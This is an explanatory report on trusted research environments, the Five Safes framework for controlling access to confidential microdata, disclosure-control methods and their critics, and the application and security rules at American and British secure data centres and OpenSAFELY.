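# Five Safes trusted research environments and output checking for confidential data

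## What is a trusted research environment, and why do data holders use one?

A trusted research environment is a controlled computing facility in which approved researchers analyse confidential records that stay inside it. Researchers can usually look at individual rows and run the statistics they need, but they cannot copy the rows and can take away only results that a checker has cleared. Statistical offices and tax authorities run such facilities, which are also called secure labs, data enclaves and research data centres. Many follow the Five Safes, a framework that splits decisions about access into projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

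*Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer, 2023) illustrates the need. It examines whether Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, lowers the death rate among adults. Earlier studies included too few people to detect an effect across the whole low-income adult population. Wyse and Meyer started from the 2010 census, linked people to their tax records to work out family income, and then added Medicaid enrolment and dates of death, using keys that stand in for names. The resulting file covered 37.5 million people. They found that expansions of the programme raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and cut the yearly risk of death by 2.5 percent. These headline results are averages, so nobody can use them to work out one person's income or date of death. The Census Bureau reviewed the paper for disclosure of confidential information before its release.

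Britain's tax authority, HMRC, applies the same principle at its Datalab, which researchers must visit in person. A 2013 HMRC briefing described computers on a separate network in a secure room, and a rule that researchers may take nothing out until staff have checked it. Advani and Summers (2020) explained in *Tax after Coronavirus Inquiry* that the rule extends to tables and charts.

### Microdata and disclosure

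Files like these hold microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms, with one row for each. Releasing anything drawn from them risks disclosure. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a reference work for European statistical offices, defines disclosure as learning something new about another person or organisation from released data.

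Identity disclosure occurs when someone links a known person to a particular row of the data and can then read everything else in that row. Attribute disclosure occurs when someone can learn something about a person even without finding their row. *Privacy Concepts*, from the LMU Open Science Center, gives the example of a survey of well-being at work in which every participant aged 40 to 50 from one department reported symptoms of burnout. A manager who knows that an employee in that group took part can infer that the employee reported symptoms too.

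A published result can cause attribute disclosure as easily as a data file can. *Statistical disclosure control*, a set of course slides from Safe Researcher Training, gives trainees two statements to compare, that no one in Shetland earns over £50,000 a year and that no one there earns over £500 million. The first would reveal an upper limit on every islander's income, but readers could have guessed the second.

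Statistical disclosure control refers to the methods that lower these risks. Hundepool and colleagues present it as a trade-off between risk and usefulness. An office avoids all risk by releasing nothing, but that helps no one, and releasing the original file maximizes both usefulness and risk. The office therefore has to set the highest risk it will tolerate and look for the most useful release that stays below it.

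### Why removing names is not enough

The obvious precaution is to delete the names. An invented file on six people from one small town shows how little that can achieve.

| Row | Sex | Year of birth | Occupation | Income | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 1971 | Teacher | £38,000 | None |
| 2 | Female | 1971 | Vet | £61,000 | Depression |
| 3 | Male | 1971 | Vet | £58,000 | Asthma |
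| 4 | Female | 1984 | Vet | £44,000 | None |
| 5 | Male | 1984 | Teacher | £36,000 | Diabetes |
| 6 | Female | 1984 | Teacher | £35,000 | Diabetes |

Suppose a neighbour knows that a certain woman is in the file, is a vet and was born in 1971. Her sex, occupation and year of birth each match at least three rows, and any two of them together match two. Only row 2 matches all three, so the neighbour learns her income and diagnosis. The file also allows attribute disclosure, because both teachers born in 1984 have diabetes.

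The neighbour is certain only because they know the woman took part. Otherwise, row 2 might belong to another vet of the same sex and age. The risk therefore depends on how rare a combination is in the population as well as in the file. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) makes this point about brain scans. Adding participants to a study does not necessarily protect the people in it, and patients with a rare condition such as a brain tumour are more exposed from the start.

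In real files the combinations multiply quickly. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex could link medical records that had no names to a public voter list. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), she counted the possible combinations on that list: two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years.

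2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 combinations, for 54,805 voters

If the voters were spread at random across those combinations, about 86 percent of them would have a unique one. Real ages cluster, so the true percentage would be lower.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the same three facts were likely to be unique for 87 percent of Americans, or 216 million people, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and arrived at 63 percent. Even the lower figure covers most of the population. Both figures measure how many people are unique, not how many an attacker would find, because the attacker also needs a second source that attaches names to the same facts.

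Matching the two sources used to take some expertise. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this by combining scattered clues with public evidence. One test used the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings released without names. The agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities where the clues were sparsest, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

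### Three ways to share data

Data holders usually choose among public files, licensed files and secure access. Anyone can download a public file, so the holder has to remove or blur whatever could identify a person, including unusual combinations of age, occupation and education. Eurostat's *Microdata Access* says that the resulting files are not very useful for science and that people often use them for training or testing.

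A licensed file, or scientific use file, goes to registered researchers who keep it on their own machines and accept conditions on its use. Because the licence offers some protection, the holder can leave in more detail. *In defence of Scientific Use Files* (Magder, Ritchie and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual treatments: removing outliers, cutting off extreme values, replacing exact figures with bands, and limiting geographic detail. A small risk of identification remains, and the holder has few ways to check whether researchers keep to the terms.

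Under secure access, the holder removes names and other direct identifiers and leaves the rest of the data largely intact. This is less convenient for researchers, who need accreditation and training. Some services bar students for lack of experience, and Magder and colleagues report that applications can sometimes take years. Researchers no longer always have to travel. In the remote systems that Hundepool and colleagues describe, the data and software stay on the statistical office's server, and only pictures of the screen reach the researcher's computer. Some offices offer a stricter variant, remote execution, in which the researcher sends in a program without seeing the records. Remote execution is slow for both sides because the office has to check the results of every failed attempt as well as the final one.

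Most researchers manage without the most detailed data. Magder and colleagues counted the users of data from one long-running British study between 2020 and 2025. The licensed file had 17,295 users, a more detailed version under a stricter licence had 1,738, and the secure version had 216. Some people download a licensed file and never use it, so the first number overstates how many people did research with the data, though hardly by enough to change the conclusion.

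The future of licensed files is disputed. A file's protection is fixed at release, while computing power and outside information keep growing, so someone should eventually be able to reverse almost any treatment. Some data professionals conclude that all personal research data belong in secure facilities. Magder and colleagues disagree. They report that research use fell dramatically when data producers moved files from licence to secure access, and they argue that people who need only coarse data would end up seeing more than they should. They also point out that some notorious leaks of "anonymised" data involved files that nobody had properly treated, including one that still contained full names. Their case is weakest on the conduct of licence holders, where they admit the evidence is largely anecdotal.

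The case for secure access is strongest where altering or removing data to protect confidentiality would ruin the dataset. Ritchie (2008), in *Secure access to confidential microdata*, included health and business records in this category. For instance, a region's only steelworks can be recognised from its turnover alone, but removing it would distort the picture of the region's economy.

### Protecting the data or checking the results

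Data holders must protect public and licensed files before releasing them. In the six-row file, the holder would have to delete two of the three columns for sex, year of birth and occupation so that each person matched at least one other on the remaining column. A larger file would lose less, but the holder would still have to decide what to remove before knowing what researchers will ask, and could not recall the file if a new source of names appeared later. Adding random errors to the values preserves more columns but makes the data less accurate.

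Checking afterwards leaves the rows unchanged and examines only the results a researcher wants to take out. Suppose the researcher asks to release the average income of the vets, £54,333, and of the teachers, £36,333. A careful checker would refuse, because each average covers only three people. Two of the vets could subtract their own incomes from the group's total of £163,000 and learn that the third earns £44,000. Averages for three thousand vets and three thousand teachers would ordinarily be safe to release, and the researcher would have calculated them from the unaltered data.

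Every output check takes staff time. Hundepool and colleagues describe the checks at Germany's research data centres as mostly manual and very time-consuming, although a person can make exceptions where an automatic system would block a command. Checking also can't stop researchers from disclosing what they remember. Magder and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write down figures from the screen and publish them without the staff noticing. A secure facility therefore also relies on its choice of people and projects. Ritchie, in *Designing a national model for data access*, contrasts this with files on the open internet, where treatment of the data is the only safeguard.

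### Origins and spread

Until the 1990s, outside researchers who wanted to use the US Census Bureau's confidential business records had to work at its headquarters near Washington, according to Penn State's grant summary, *Expanding Access to Census Data*. The grant paid for a research data centre in Boston, which opened in 1994 and which the Census Bureau's *Boston* page calls the first remote one. Gray (2020), its director, recalled that the centres held only census data at first and added health data later; 15 new locations opened between 2015 and 2020. Britain had a centre for health data in the 1980s, according to Ritchie (2008), but nothing comparable for business data until the Office for National Statistics opened its Virtual Microdata Laboratory in January 2004, with ten academic users. Universities gained remote access to a similar service in 2011; before that, researchers had to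 travel to the statistics office, according to Woollard (2022) in *Marking 10 years of UKDS SecureLab*. The tax Datalab opened the same year, according to HMRC (2014). The 2004 laboratory is now the Secure Research Service and has about 1,900 researchers. Its holdings include the linked health and education records of around 20 million children born in England, according to South and Corti in *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service*.

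AI developers hold a different kind of confidential material. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Records of safety tests may also contain hazardous details. A regulator judging whether a model is safe may therefore need a finding that outsiders can use without access to the confidential material behind it, like the one Wyse and Meyer's readers received.

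## What are the Five Safes, and how do the five controls work together?

A data holder using the Five Safes considers the project, people, setting, data and outputs one at a time, then judges whether the whole arrangement adequately protects the people in the records.

Felix Ritchie devised the framework at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). It explained how the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a secure facility that the ONS board was considering in early 2003 and that opened in 2004, would protect its records. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) says the original version covered only projects, people, settings and outputs. Ritchie's team added data by 2008 so that the framework could also describe the files ONS published or licensed. An American facility, the NORC Data Enclave, had adopted the four-part version in 2005, which is why many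 American versions still have four parts, according to *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* (Ritchie and Green).

Desai, Ritchie and Welpton published the first detailed description of the framework in 2016, in *Five Safes*. Earlier papers had mostly used it while discussing other topics, under names such as the "VML security model". Desai and colleagues credit the present name to an unknown New Zealander who typed "felix ritchie Five Safes" into Google in 2013.

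### The five questions

The projects control concerns whether the proposed use of the data is appropriate. The framework's website, *The Five Safes*, adds "lawful, ethical and sensible". If a study is likely to criticise the organisation that holds the data, for example, the organisation has to decide whether that is a reason to refuse. Desai and colleagues describe four levels of checking: none, a record of who the researchers are, a legal and ethical checklist, and review by experts. They also count refusing a worthwhile study as a risk, because society loses the findings it would have produced.

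The "people" control concerns whether the data holder can trust researchers to use the data properly. According to Desai and colleagues, most errors by academics are honest mistakes. The next most common problem is researchers breaking a rule because it is inconvenient, not because they want to identify anyone. Training that explains the reasons for the rules addresses both problems. Threats of prosecution are less persuasive, since Desai and colleagues knew of no statistical office that had ever brought a criminal case against a researcher.

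Safe settings means that arrangements such as the room, the network and the procedures limit unauthorised use. Rules with that aim can have odd effects. Desai and colleagues recall a project in which the researchers had to destroy every copy of a file at the end, including backups. The server backed itself up overnight, so they had to upload the file and remove it every working day.

For safe data, the holder considers how easily someone could identify a person from the records. Deleting names does little to protect a 109-year-old man in Brussels, because his age and city are enough to identify him. For safe outputs, the concern is whether the results could reveal something about a particular person or company. If a paper mentions that Company X accounts for almost all of the variation in the paper's figures, readers learn something about Company X.

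### A scale, not a guarantee

The word "safe" is unfortunate because it suggests a guarantee, whereas Desai and colleagues write that safety is "a measure, not a state". Under "safe data", for example, a data holder assesses how identifying the data are. They may well be highly identifying, and secure labs routinely hold such data.

The five controls have to be acceptable as a combination. Desai and colleagues compare this with choosing where to eat. A Michelin-starred restaurant has the best food, but it can't compete with a kebab van at half past two in the morning. Steve McEachern of the Australian Data Archive likened the framework to a graphic equaliser, whose sliders a listener adjusts until the overall sound is right.

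The holder still begins by assessing each control separately. Suppose a statistical office is deciding whether to let epidemiologists use a dataset. Desai and colleagues argue that "It depends on the facility" is an unhelpful answer, because the ethics of the study do not change with the computer. The office should judge the project assuming that a suitable facility exists, and treat the other controls in the same way. Only then does it combine the decisions. If no suitable facility exists, the arrangement fails on settings, although the study is as worthwhile as before.

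This order of work separates the questions so that each group of specialists can get on with its own part. Ritchie observes in *The 'Five Safes'* that specialists tend to pull the discussion towards what they know. Statisticians want to talk about protecting the data, and IT staff want to specify the computers first.

### One dataset in three settings

ONS offers its Quarterly Labour Force Survey in public, licensed and secure versions. The table shows the levels of control for each version of a similar survey. The levels come from Green and Ritchie, and the woman in the last row is invented.

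| Control | Public file | Licensed file | Secure lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some: online application | High: staff review each application |
| People | None | Some: licence terms | High: compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Some: online guidance | High: isolated computers |
| Outputs | None | None | High: staff check every result |
| Data | Very high: full anonymisation | High: for example, little geographical detail | Minimal: removal of names and other direct identifiers |
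| *What a user sees of one respondent* | *Woman, 60 or over, professional job, Scotland* | *Woman, 61, professional job, Scotland, earns £55,000 to £60,000* | *Woman, 61, vet, Lerwick, earns £58,240* |

From left to right, the first four controls get stricter and the data itself becomes less protected. The licensed file still has much of its detail removed because researchers can be careless or forgetful, as *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, points out. The vet from Lerwick would be easy to recognise in the secure lab's data, and limits on who sees her record, where they see it and what they can take away protect her.

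Ritchie and his co-authors prefer to decide how to change the data last, once they know who will use them, why and where. The other controls take time and money, but only changes to the data remove information that a researcher might need. A public file is expensive to prepare but costs almost nothing per extra user, while a secure lab has to pay for applications, training and output checks for as long as it runs.

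The line between data and outputs is less clear than the table implies. In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, Bailie and Gong (2025) also rate several forms of access, but they give a public file low control over data and very high control over outputs, almost the reverse of Green and Ritchie's ratings. This is because they treat a public file as a result released to the public, not as detailed records provided to researchers. The precautions are the same under either description, but anyone comparing two organisations' ratings needs to know which convention each one used.

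Bailie and Gong also consider an arrangement in which the controls do not all tighten or loosen together. Researchers write their programs using synthetic data (artificial records that resemble the real ones), and the statistical office then runs the programs on the real records. Control is high over projects and outputs and medium over people, settings and data.

### Statistical and managerial controls

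Ritchie classes data and outputs as statistical controls and the other three as managerial. A statistician can assess data and outputs by counting, for example, how many people share a combination of characteristics or how many firms contribute to a total. A statistician cannot determine this way whether a study serves the public, whether an applicant will follow the rules or whether a network is secure, so those questions go to ethics committees, lawyers, trainers and IT staff.

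The division mattered in 2003 because the law depended on whether data were "identifiable", which gave statistical anonymisation the dominant role. The framework gave the managerial controls equal weight. Desai and colleagues go further and describe their approach as "users first; statistics last".

Even the statistical controls depend on judgement. One common measure, k-anonymity, requires each person in a file to share their identifying characteristics with at least *k* − 1 others, so an intruder who knows those characteristics has at best a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right record. But someone has to choose *k* and guess which characteristics an intruder would know. Desai and colleagues compare two files. In a very cautious one, *k* is ten and every categorical variable is treated as identifying. In a licensed one, *k* is three and only age, gender and detailed geography are treated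 as identifying, which is reasonable only if intruders are unlikely to know anything else.

### Does it need firmer rules or more headings?

Desai and colleagues concede that the framework arguably solves no problem, since it only structures discussion. A data holder can work through all five headings and still produce a terrible plan. Green and Ritchie invent an example in which staff skip the ethics review, give the data to people who promise to look after it, and leave in all the detail because they found no one they knew in the data. They also mention a British government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they call meaningless.

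Green and Ritchie argue that measuring each control would produce spurious numbers. The public benefit of a study and the strength of a firewall have no common unit. The controls also affect one another. A researcher's chance of making a mistake depends on the computer system, and the system works better if the researcher has had training. Even the risk in a data file, which software can calculate to many decimal places, depends on assumptions about what an attacker knows and wants.

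This is a good argument against a single safety score but a weaker one against minimum standards, because a regulator could require training or a check of every output without scoring either. An Australian research group, CADRE, has written a checklist to make data managers' judgements more consistent.

Ritchie has himself questioned whether the five controls deserve equal standing. In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava describe a training exercise in which participants rank the controls. Over the years, participants have made good cases for each of the five as the most important. Ritchie and Tava came to see projects as the most important after following the public consultation on Australia's data-sharing law. Most concerns there were about purpose, such as who decides what is in the public interest and what stops someone from reusing data without approval. They suggest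 "One Plus Four Safes" because there is no point in designing the other four controls if a project's benefits do not outweigh its costs and risks.

Green and Ritchie still hold that no control has inherent priority. For instance, the level of detail in the data is sometimes already fixed, and the other controls have to fit around it. This is compatible with putting purpose first if "first" refers only to the order of decisions, since a worthy purpose does not make a weak lab more secure. However, Bailie and Gong note that practitioners accept riskier choices in the other controls when a project is of great public interest, even though public interest does not reduce the risk of disclosure. They conclude that the framework is partly a way of deciding how much risk is justified.

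Other authors want more headings. The Australian Computer Society proposed five more: organisations, lifecycle, outcomes, use and response (dealing with accidents). The UK Health Data Research Alliance suggested "safe return", under which results could go back to the original data holder, who would re-identify patients to treat them. Groos and van Veen wanted "safe law", because legal compliance is an absolute requirement that should not be traded against other controls.

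Green and Ritchie reply that these matters fit under the existing headings and that extra headings would overlap. For example, it is hard to say where outcomes end and use begins, or why neither belongs under projects. They accept that a separate heading for accidents might force organisations to confront the subject. This matters because a topic that could fit under several headings is easy to leave out of all of them.

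Bailie and Gong also identify some gaps in the framework. It does not distinguish between results that the researcher publishes and those that the statistical office publishes, or between a figure on a newspaper's front page and one at the end of a long policy document. It is a self-assessment, and it assumes that the office has the public's permission to hold the records.

### An equaliser or a house of cards?

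In the most hostile critique, *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) object that the framework contains no objective standard, so an organisation can declare its data safe even when nothing prevents re-identification. They also think the word "safe" breeds complacency. A cyclist may have a helmet, good lights and a well-maintained bike, but the greatest danger is still a driver, whom none of these can control. In data protection, the driver is an outside dataset that someone can link to the released one. New datasets keep appearing, and they complain that the framework treats risk as fixed at release.

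Their most serious objection is to the equaliser analogy. An equaliser's sliders move independently, but they argue that the five controls depend on one another, so a weakness in one undermines the others. A data holder who doubts a researcher may therefore be unable to compensate by tightening other controls. Stricter project review may not help, because the researcher writes the project description. A remote system may not help, because a determined user can record the screen. Even in a guarded room, the researcher can memorise a few records.

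In their brief direct reply, Green and Ritchie say that Culnane and colleagues attack a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard is possible. This is only partly fair. Culnane and colleagues do attack absolute safety, but they also acknowledge that safety is a matter of degree and complain that nobody has defined the scale.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the controls are independent. Green and Ritchie write that the Five Safes "are very definitely not" independent. Their criticism is understandable, because Desai and colleagues had headed a section of the 2016 paper "Dimensions are independent". But Desai and colleagues meant that a data holder can consider each control separately before judging them together.

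Comparing the three settings suggests that each metaphor fits different cases. If anonymisation works, it removes the need to trust the user, as the equaliser implies, though Culnane and colleagues doubt that it works for detailed records about individuals. Once detailed records are on someone's screen, nothing fully replaces trust, so the house of cards fits better. How much this matters depends on how often researchers set out to do harm, and Desai and colleagues report experience suggesting that this is rare.

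Culnane and colleagues would prefer rigorous technical measures, especially differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that a result barely depends on whether any one person is in the data. They say an organisation that releases aggregate statistics this way does not need the Five Safes. Bailie and Gong disagree, because differential privacy deals only with certain aspects of data and outputs. It cannot determine who should see the original records or for what purpose.

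Bailie and Gong grant that the framework has no benchmarks and offers no guarantees. They defend the underlying theory, that disclosure risk has five dimensions, and maintain that most critics are really attacking the guidelines for applying it. They propose treating the five as conditions for a socially acceptable release, which avoids having to add up the risks, but they do not try to refute the claim that one weak control can cause the others to fail. A data holder would still need to know whether one failure had undone the other protections.

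### Adoption in law

Culnane and colleagues also feared that the framework would weaken privacy rights if governments, particularly in Australia, used it in place of existing privacy law. South Australia had written the five controls into its Public Sector (Data Sharing) Act 2016, although it had no privacy law for its public sector. Green and Ritchie list New South Wales and Victoria among the states whose legislation uses the framework.

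Elsewhere the framework's influence is less explicit. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 provides for accreditation along similar lines. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also recognises both organisational and technical protections, though it does not cite the framework. Bailie and Gong report that a federal advisory committee in the United States has recommended wider use of the Five Safes across government.

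Australia's federal government took the framework furthest, turning it into five "data sharing principles" in the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022. Officials chose that name partly because "safe" confused people outside the field. Green and Ritchie expected the project to become a benchmark.

The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), led by independent reviewer Stephen King, found that the Act had not achieved its objectives. By August 2024, the Act had produced one data asset, on disability. An informal survey of 19 federal agencies in June 2024 found more than 11,000 data-sharing agreements outside the Act, though some may predate it. The iTnews article *Government data sharing law falls flat* reported that only eight agreements were on the Act's own register.

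King attributes the failure largely to a complex and prescriptive law that agencies can ignore. Agencies can also refuse any request to share data. These faults in the surrounding legislation do not show that the five principles are wrong. But Green and Ritchie had presented the Act as a leading example of regulation by broad principle, while King wants it to be more principles-based. He also wants agencies to share data by default and refuse only in limited circumstances, subject to review.

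The Act will lapse on 1 April 2027 unless parliament amends it, and King favours letting it lapse if the government rejects his central recommendations. The finance minister tabled King's report on 3 March 2026, according to the Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026), a briefing for budget hearings. The government was still considering its response as of June 2026, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act*.

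## How do researchers get into secure data centres in the United States and Britain?

In both countries, researchers must get approval for a specific study and separately qualify to see the records. American officials investigate the applicant's background, while British officials rely more on training and a test.

The main American facilities are the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), which the Census Bureau runs with partner institutions. Most are on college campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. In Britain, researchers can access official data through the ONS Secure Research Service or through SecureLab, which the UK Data Service runs from the University of Essex.

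### Applying in the United States

An economist at an American university might want to know whether factories that buy new machinery later hire more people. She would need the Census Bureau's records of individual factories. She would first contact the administrator of the nearest centre, who can comment on drafts of her proposal. She would also ask the centre's executive director about the access fee, which varies between centres.

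She then applies through the Standard Application Process, a shared online form for requesting confidential data from 16 federal statistical agencies and units. Congress ordered it in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, and the website opened in December 2022. Before that, each agency had its own procedure. The catalogue now lists 1,564 datasets, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the website.

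According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, the economist must show reviewers that public data could not answer her question, that the study is feasible and that she can protect the factories' identities in her results. Her purpose must also be statistical, which rules out commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. Congress could change the law for all factories because of her findings, but an inspector could not use the records to decide how to treat a particular factory.

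The economist must also show that her study will benefit the Census Bureau itself in at least one of 13 ways. This condition comes from Title 13 of the US Code, the census law, which lets the bureau bring in outsiders only to help with its own work. She might offer to find out why some factories leave the question on machinery blank, so that the bureau can improve its survey. The bureau could not approve her study for its public benefit alone, however large.

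At the end of the project, the researcher has to report on the benefits she promised. The U.S. Census Bureau says in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) that it will not release a project's final results until it has this report. It also requires at least one working paper and a technical report detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the benefits.

At least two subject specialists review each proposal. Other staff check the policy issues, the disclosure risk and whether the data are available. The bureau allows up to 12 weeks for these reviews, though organisations that supplied some of the records may add their own.

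### The background investigation and the oath

After her project is approved, the economist still needs Special Sworn Status to enter the data centre. This makes her a kind of temporary, unpaid member of the bureau's staff for the purposes of confidentiality law. Agencies start collecting security information only after they approve an application, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data*.

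Applicants to the U.S. Census Bureau first complete paperwork, fingerprinting, a notarised document and online training. They then complete an online background check, which covers where they have lived, studied, worked and travelled and includes references. The last stage is an interview. The Census Bureau carries out the initial review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out the final one. The bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months, and longer if they are foreign nationals.

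Applicants need the backing of an American institution and must have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months. The residence rule applies to citizens too. An American who came home after three straight years abroad would have to wait another three years to qualify, because only then would the past five years include 36 months at home. Researchers must also stay resident in the country during the project, and the bureau suspends the status of anyone who works abroad for three months or more.

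The economist then swears a lifetime oath to protect the data. If she discloses confidential information, she faces the same penalties as a Census Bureau employee: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

The researcher has to renew her status every year and repeat courses on data stewardship, census law, tax law and computer security. Even researchers whose projects involve no tax records take the tax course, because they might see someone else's.

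Desai and colleagues knew of no prosecutions, so the bureau's administrative penalties may matter more from day to day. If the economist emailed a co-author an average that nobody had cleared, the bureau would suspend her access for a first offence, even if it would have approved the figure. It would also send her a warning letter, usually copied to her head of department. A second offence brings a one-year ban on applying for new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban.

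If the average revealed confidential information, the bureau would suspend her sworn status immediately and could refer the case to the Department of Justice. Two breaches at a centre within 12 months can also close it, so the host university has a reason to prevent them too.

### Inside an American centre

Researchers open the door with a government badge, and each must scan their own even when walking in behind a colleague. Except in an emergency, they may not let anyone else in, including cleaners, security guards and researchers who have forgotten their badges.

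The room contains no data files. The researcher works at a thin client, a computer without a hard drive, connected to the Census Bureau's central servers, so a thief who took the terminal would get no records. Because every centre connects to the same servers, a co-author in another city can work in the same project folder.

The network has no connection to email or the internet, and researchers may not bring in laptops, tablets or USB drives. The U.S. Census Bureau's February 2026 handbook lets researchers keep a phone with them and play downloaded music, but not call, text or browse. However, the bureau's application page, revised in June 2026, lists "no cell phone or internet use" among the restrictions.

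If the economist wants to add outside data, she sends the file to the bureau, whose staff upload it. Linking her own records on individuals to the bureau's records costs at least $25,000 per dataset, because the bureau must first replace names and other identifiers with a code that matches its own.

Handwritten notes cannot leave the room. A researcher who wants to keep one must type it up and submit it for review like any other result. Printers add a warning to every page, and researchers must log each time they print or shred a page containing tax information.

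The rules also cover conversation outside the centre. The economist may not tell anyone that machinery seems to increase hiring, even if she gives no numbers and is talking to a co-author who has sworn the same oath. She also may not mention that a particular company is in the data. She and her co-author can discuss uncleared results through a messaging program inside the project folder. If she needs only the direction of an effect and its statistical significance for a conference, she can ask for a faster review. For ordinary results, the bureau advises allowing six weeks.

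It is illegal for even a sworn researcher to browse confidential records out of curiosity, and the bureau will not release results outside the approved topic. It rarely agrees to widen a project and never does so more than twice. If a journal's referees ask for more work after the project ends, the researcher can apply to return for up to a year.

Some researchers can work remotely, but the U.S. Census Bureau limits this to projects that use no federal tax information, and newcomers have to start in a centre. Projects on businesses generally use tax information, so the economist would probably have to keep travelling to a centre.

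### Applying in Britain

Suppose a researcher at a university in Leeds wants to study pay gaps between employers using the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings. The usual legal route to such data is the Digital Economy Act 2017, which requires the UK Statistics Authority to accredit the researcher, the project and the facility.

For full accreditation, ONS asks for a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. Someone with neither can apply for provisional accreditation under a fully accredited researcher at the same organisation, who must take responsibility if the newcomer breaks the rules. ONS does not list fingerprints, a background investigation or an interview among the steps.

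The Leeds researcher opens an online account, has ONS verify his qualifications and takes Safe Researcher Training, which ONS offers free. The course covers data security, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control. Felix Ritchie designed it for ONS in 2017, according to the course's website. Three organisations teach it in their own ways, but everyone takes the same test.

After passing the test, British researchers accept a declaration that commits them to protecting the data. Their names go on a public register unless they give the Authority a reason to leave them off. Full accreditation lasts five years and provisional accreditation three, and researchers have to pass the test again to renew. Before starting work, they must show that they understand how results can reveal people's identities. American researchers repeat their training every year.

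These requirements may change. ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation that closed on 23 October 2026, proposed accepting two years of applied research experience instead of three. It also proposed that facilities try to detect researchers who use virtual private networks to hide that they are abroad. Facilities would have to set target times for providing access and checking outputs, and publish their performance where appropriate.

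The researcher also needs approval for his project. Unlike the American economist, he does not have to help the statistical office, but his study must serve the public good and he must make its findings publicly available. The UK Data Service's *Apply to access ONS data* describes the checks his application goes through if he chooses SecureLab. The service's staff examine the methods and the likely public benefit, and the UK Statistics Authority then checks the ethics. The data's owners decide next, and may ask for changes. The Authority's Research Accreditation Panel gives final approval.

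The researcher's university also has to sign a contract with him and the University of Essex. Essex does not accept edits to the contract, and whoever signs for the university must be senior enough to take legal responsibility on behalf of the whole institution. PhD students have to apply with their supervisors, who must complete the forms and attend any training the service requires (Clarke, 2026, *How to access controlled data at the UK Data Service*).

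Training and computer checks go on while others review the project. The UK Data Service estimates that a well-prepared application takes about three to four months if the data owners ask for no changes.

The researcher could instead apply to the Secure Research Service. In 2025 ONS replaced its application system with one where researchers add datasets to a "shopping basket" and then fill in an online form, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*. ADR UK is a partnership that funds and promotes research on government records.

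### Where British researchers sit

ONS gives each project one of three access levels, set by the most restrictive dataset in it. At the strictest level, researchers must use a secure room. At the next, they may also work in an approved office, and at the most relaxed, they may work from home. The employer needs an agreement with ONS for office or home access. If the Leeds researcher's project permits home working but his university has approval only for its offices, he has to go to the office.

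Researchers without such an agreement can use ONS's rooms in Hampshire and South Wales, which open on weekdays from nine to four. They can also book a SafePod, a small self-contained secure room, usually at a university. The 24th and last SafePod is at St Andrews, according to ADR UK's *Our data services*. SafePoint, a newer site at the London School of Economics, has desks for more than one person.

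SecureLab users have similar choices. They can connect from a computer that belongs to their institution and stays on its premises, from a SafePod, or from a room at Essex. Some projects also qualify for home working after a separate application.

The British restrictions resemble the American ones. ONS forbids access from abroad, monitors use continuously and allows phones only for receiving login codes. People working from home must work at their registered address. Breaking the access rules can lead to suspension, and the 2017 Act makes some disclosures of personal information a crime.

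Working from home saves researchers time but gives the data holder less control over the room. The University of Dundee tells its staff that office and home access to the Secure Research Service is free and available at any hour. But registering an address does not stop someone else in the house from seeing the screen, so ONS has to rely more on the researcher's training and honesty than it would in a SafePod.

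### OpenSAFELY: sending code to the records

SecureLab and the American centres let approved researchers look at individual records, but OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, lets researchers analyse records without seeing them. In *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, the Bennett Institute, the Oxford University group behind the platform, described how it worked in 2023, when it covered the family doctors' records of more than 58 million people.

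Suppose a researcher wants to compare hospital admissions among vaccinated and unvaccinated people with asthma. She writes a program that defines the two groups and the comparison, then tests it on synthetic records, or dummy data. Once the program works, OpenSAFELY runs it on the servers of the companies that already store the doctors' records, so nobody has to send her a copy.

OpenSAFELY separates access into four levels. Only developers at the record companies can see the original records. A small number of OpenSAFELY engineers can see a version in which codes replace direct identifiers, and a similarly small group can see the extracts for particular studies to check the quality of the data. Researchers can see only the fourth level, which contains the combined results, such as the number of admissions in each group.

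Researchers never see the rows, so they cannot memorise or copy them. OpenSAFELY also avoids some of the delay of older remote-execution systems, because researchers can find many mistakes with the dummy data and look at combined results inside the system before asking to release any. Those results can still disclose something about one person, so two people check every output before release.

The design is also harder for researchers to use. As well as passing Safe Researcher Training, they must already know how to program, manage versions of their code and work with health records. They can use only variables the platform has defined in advance. If a result looks odd, they cannot open the records behind it to find out why.

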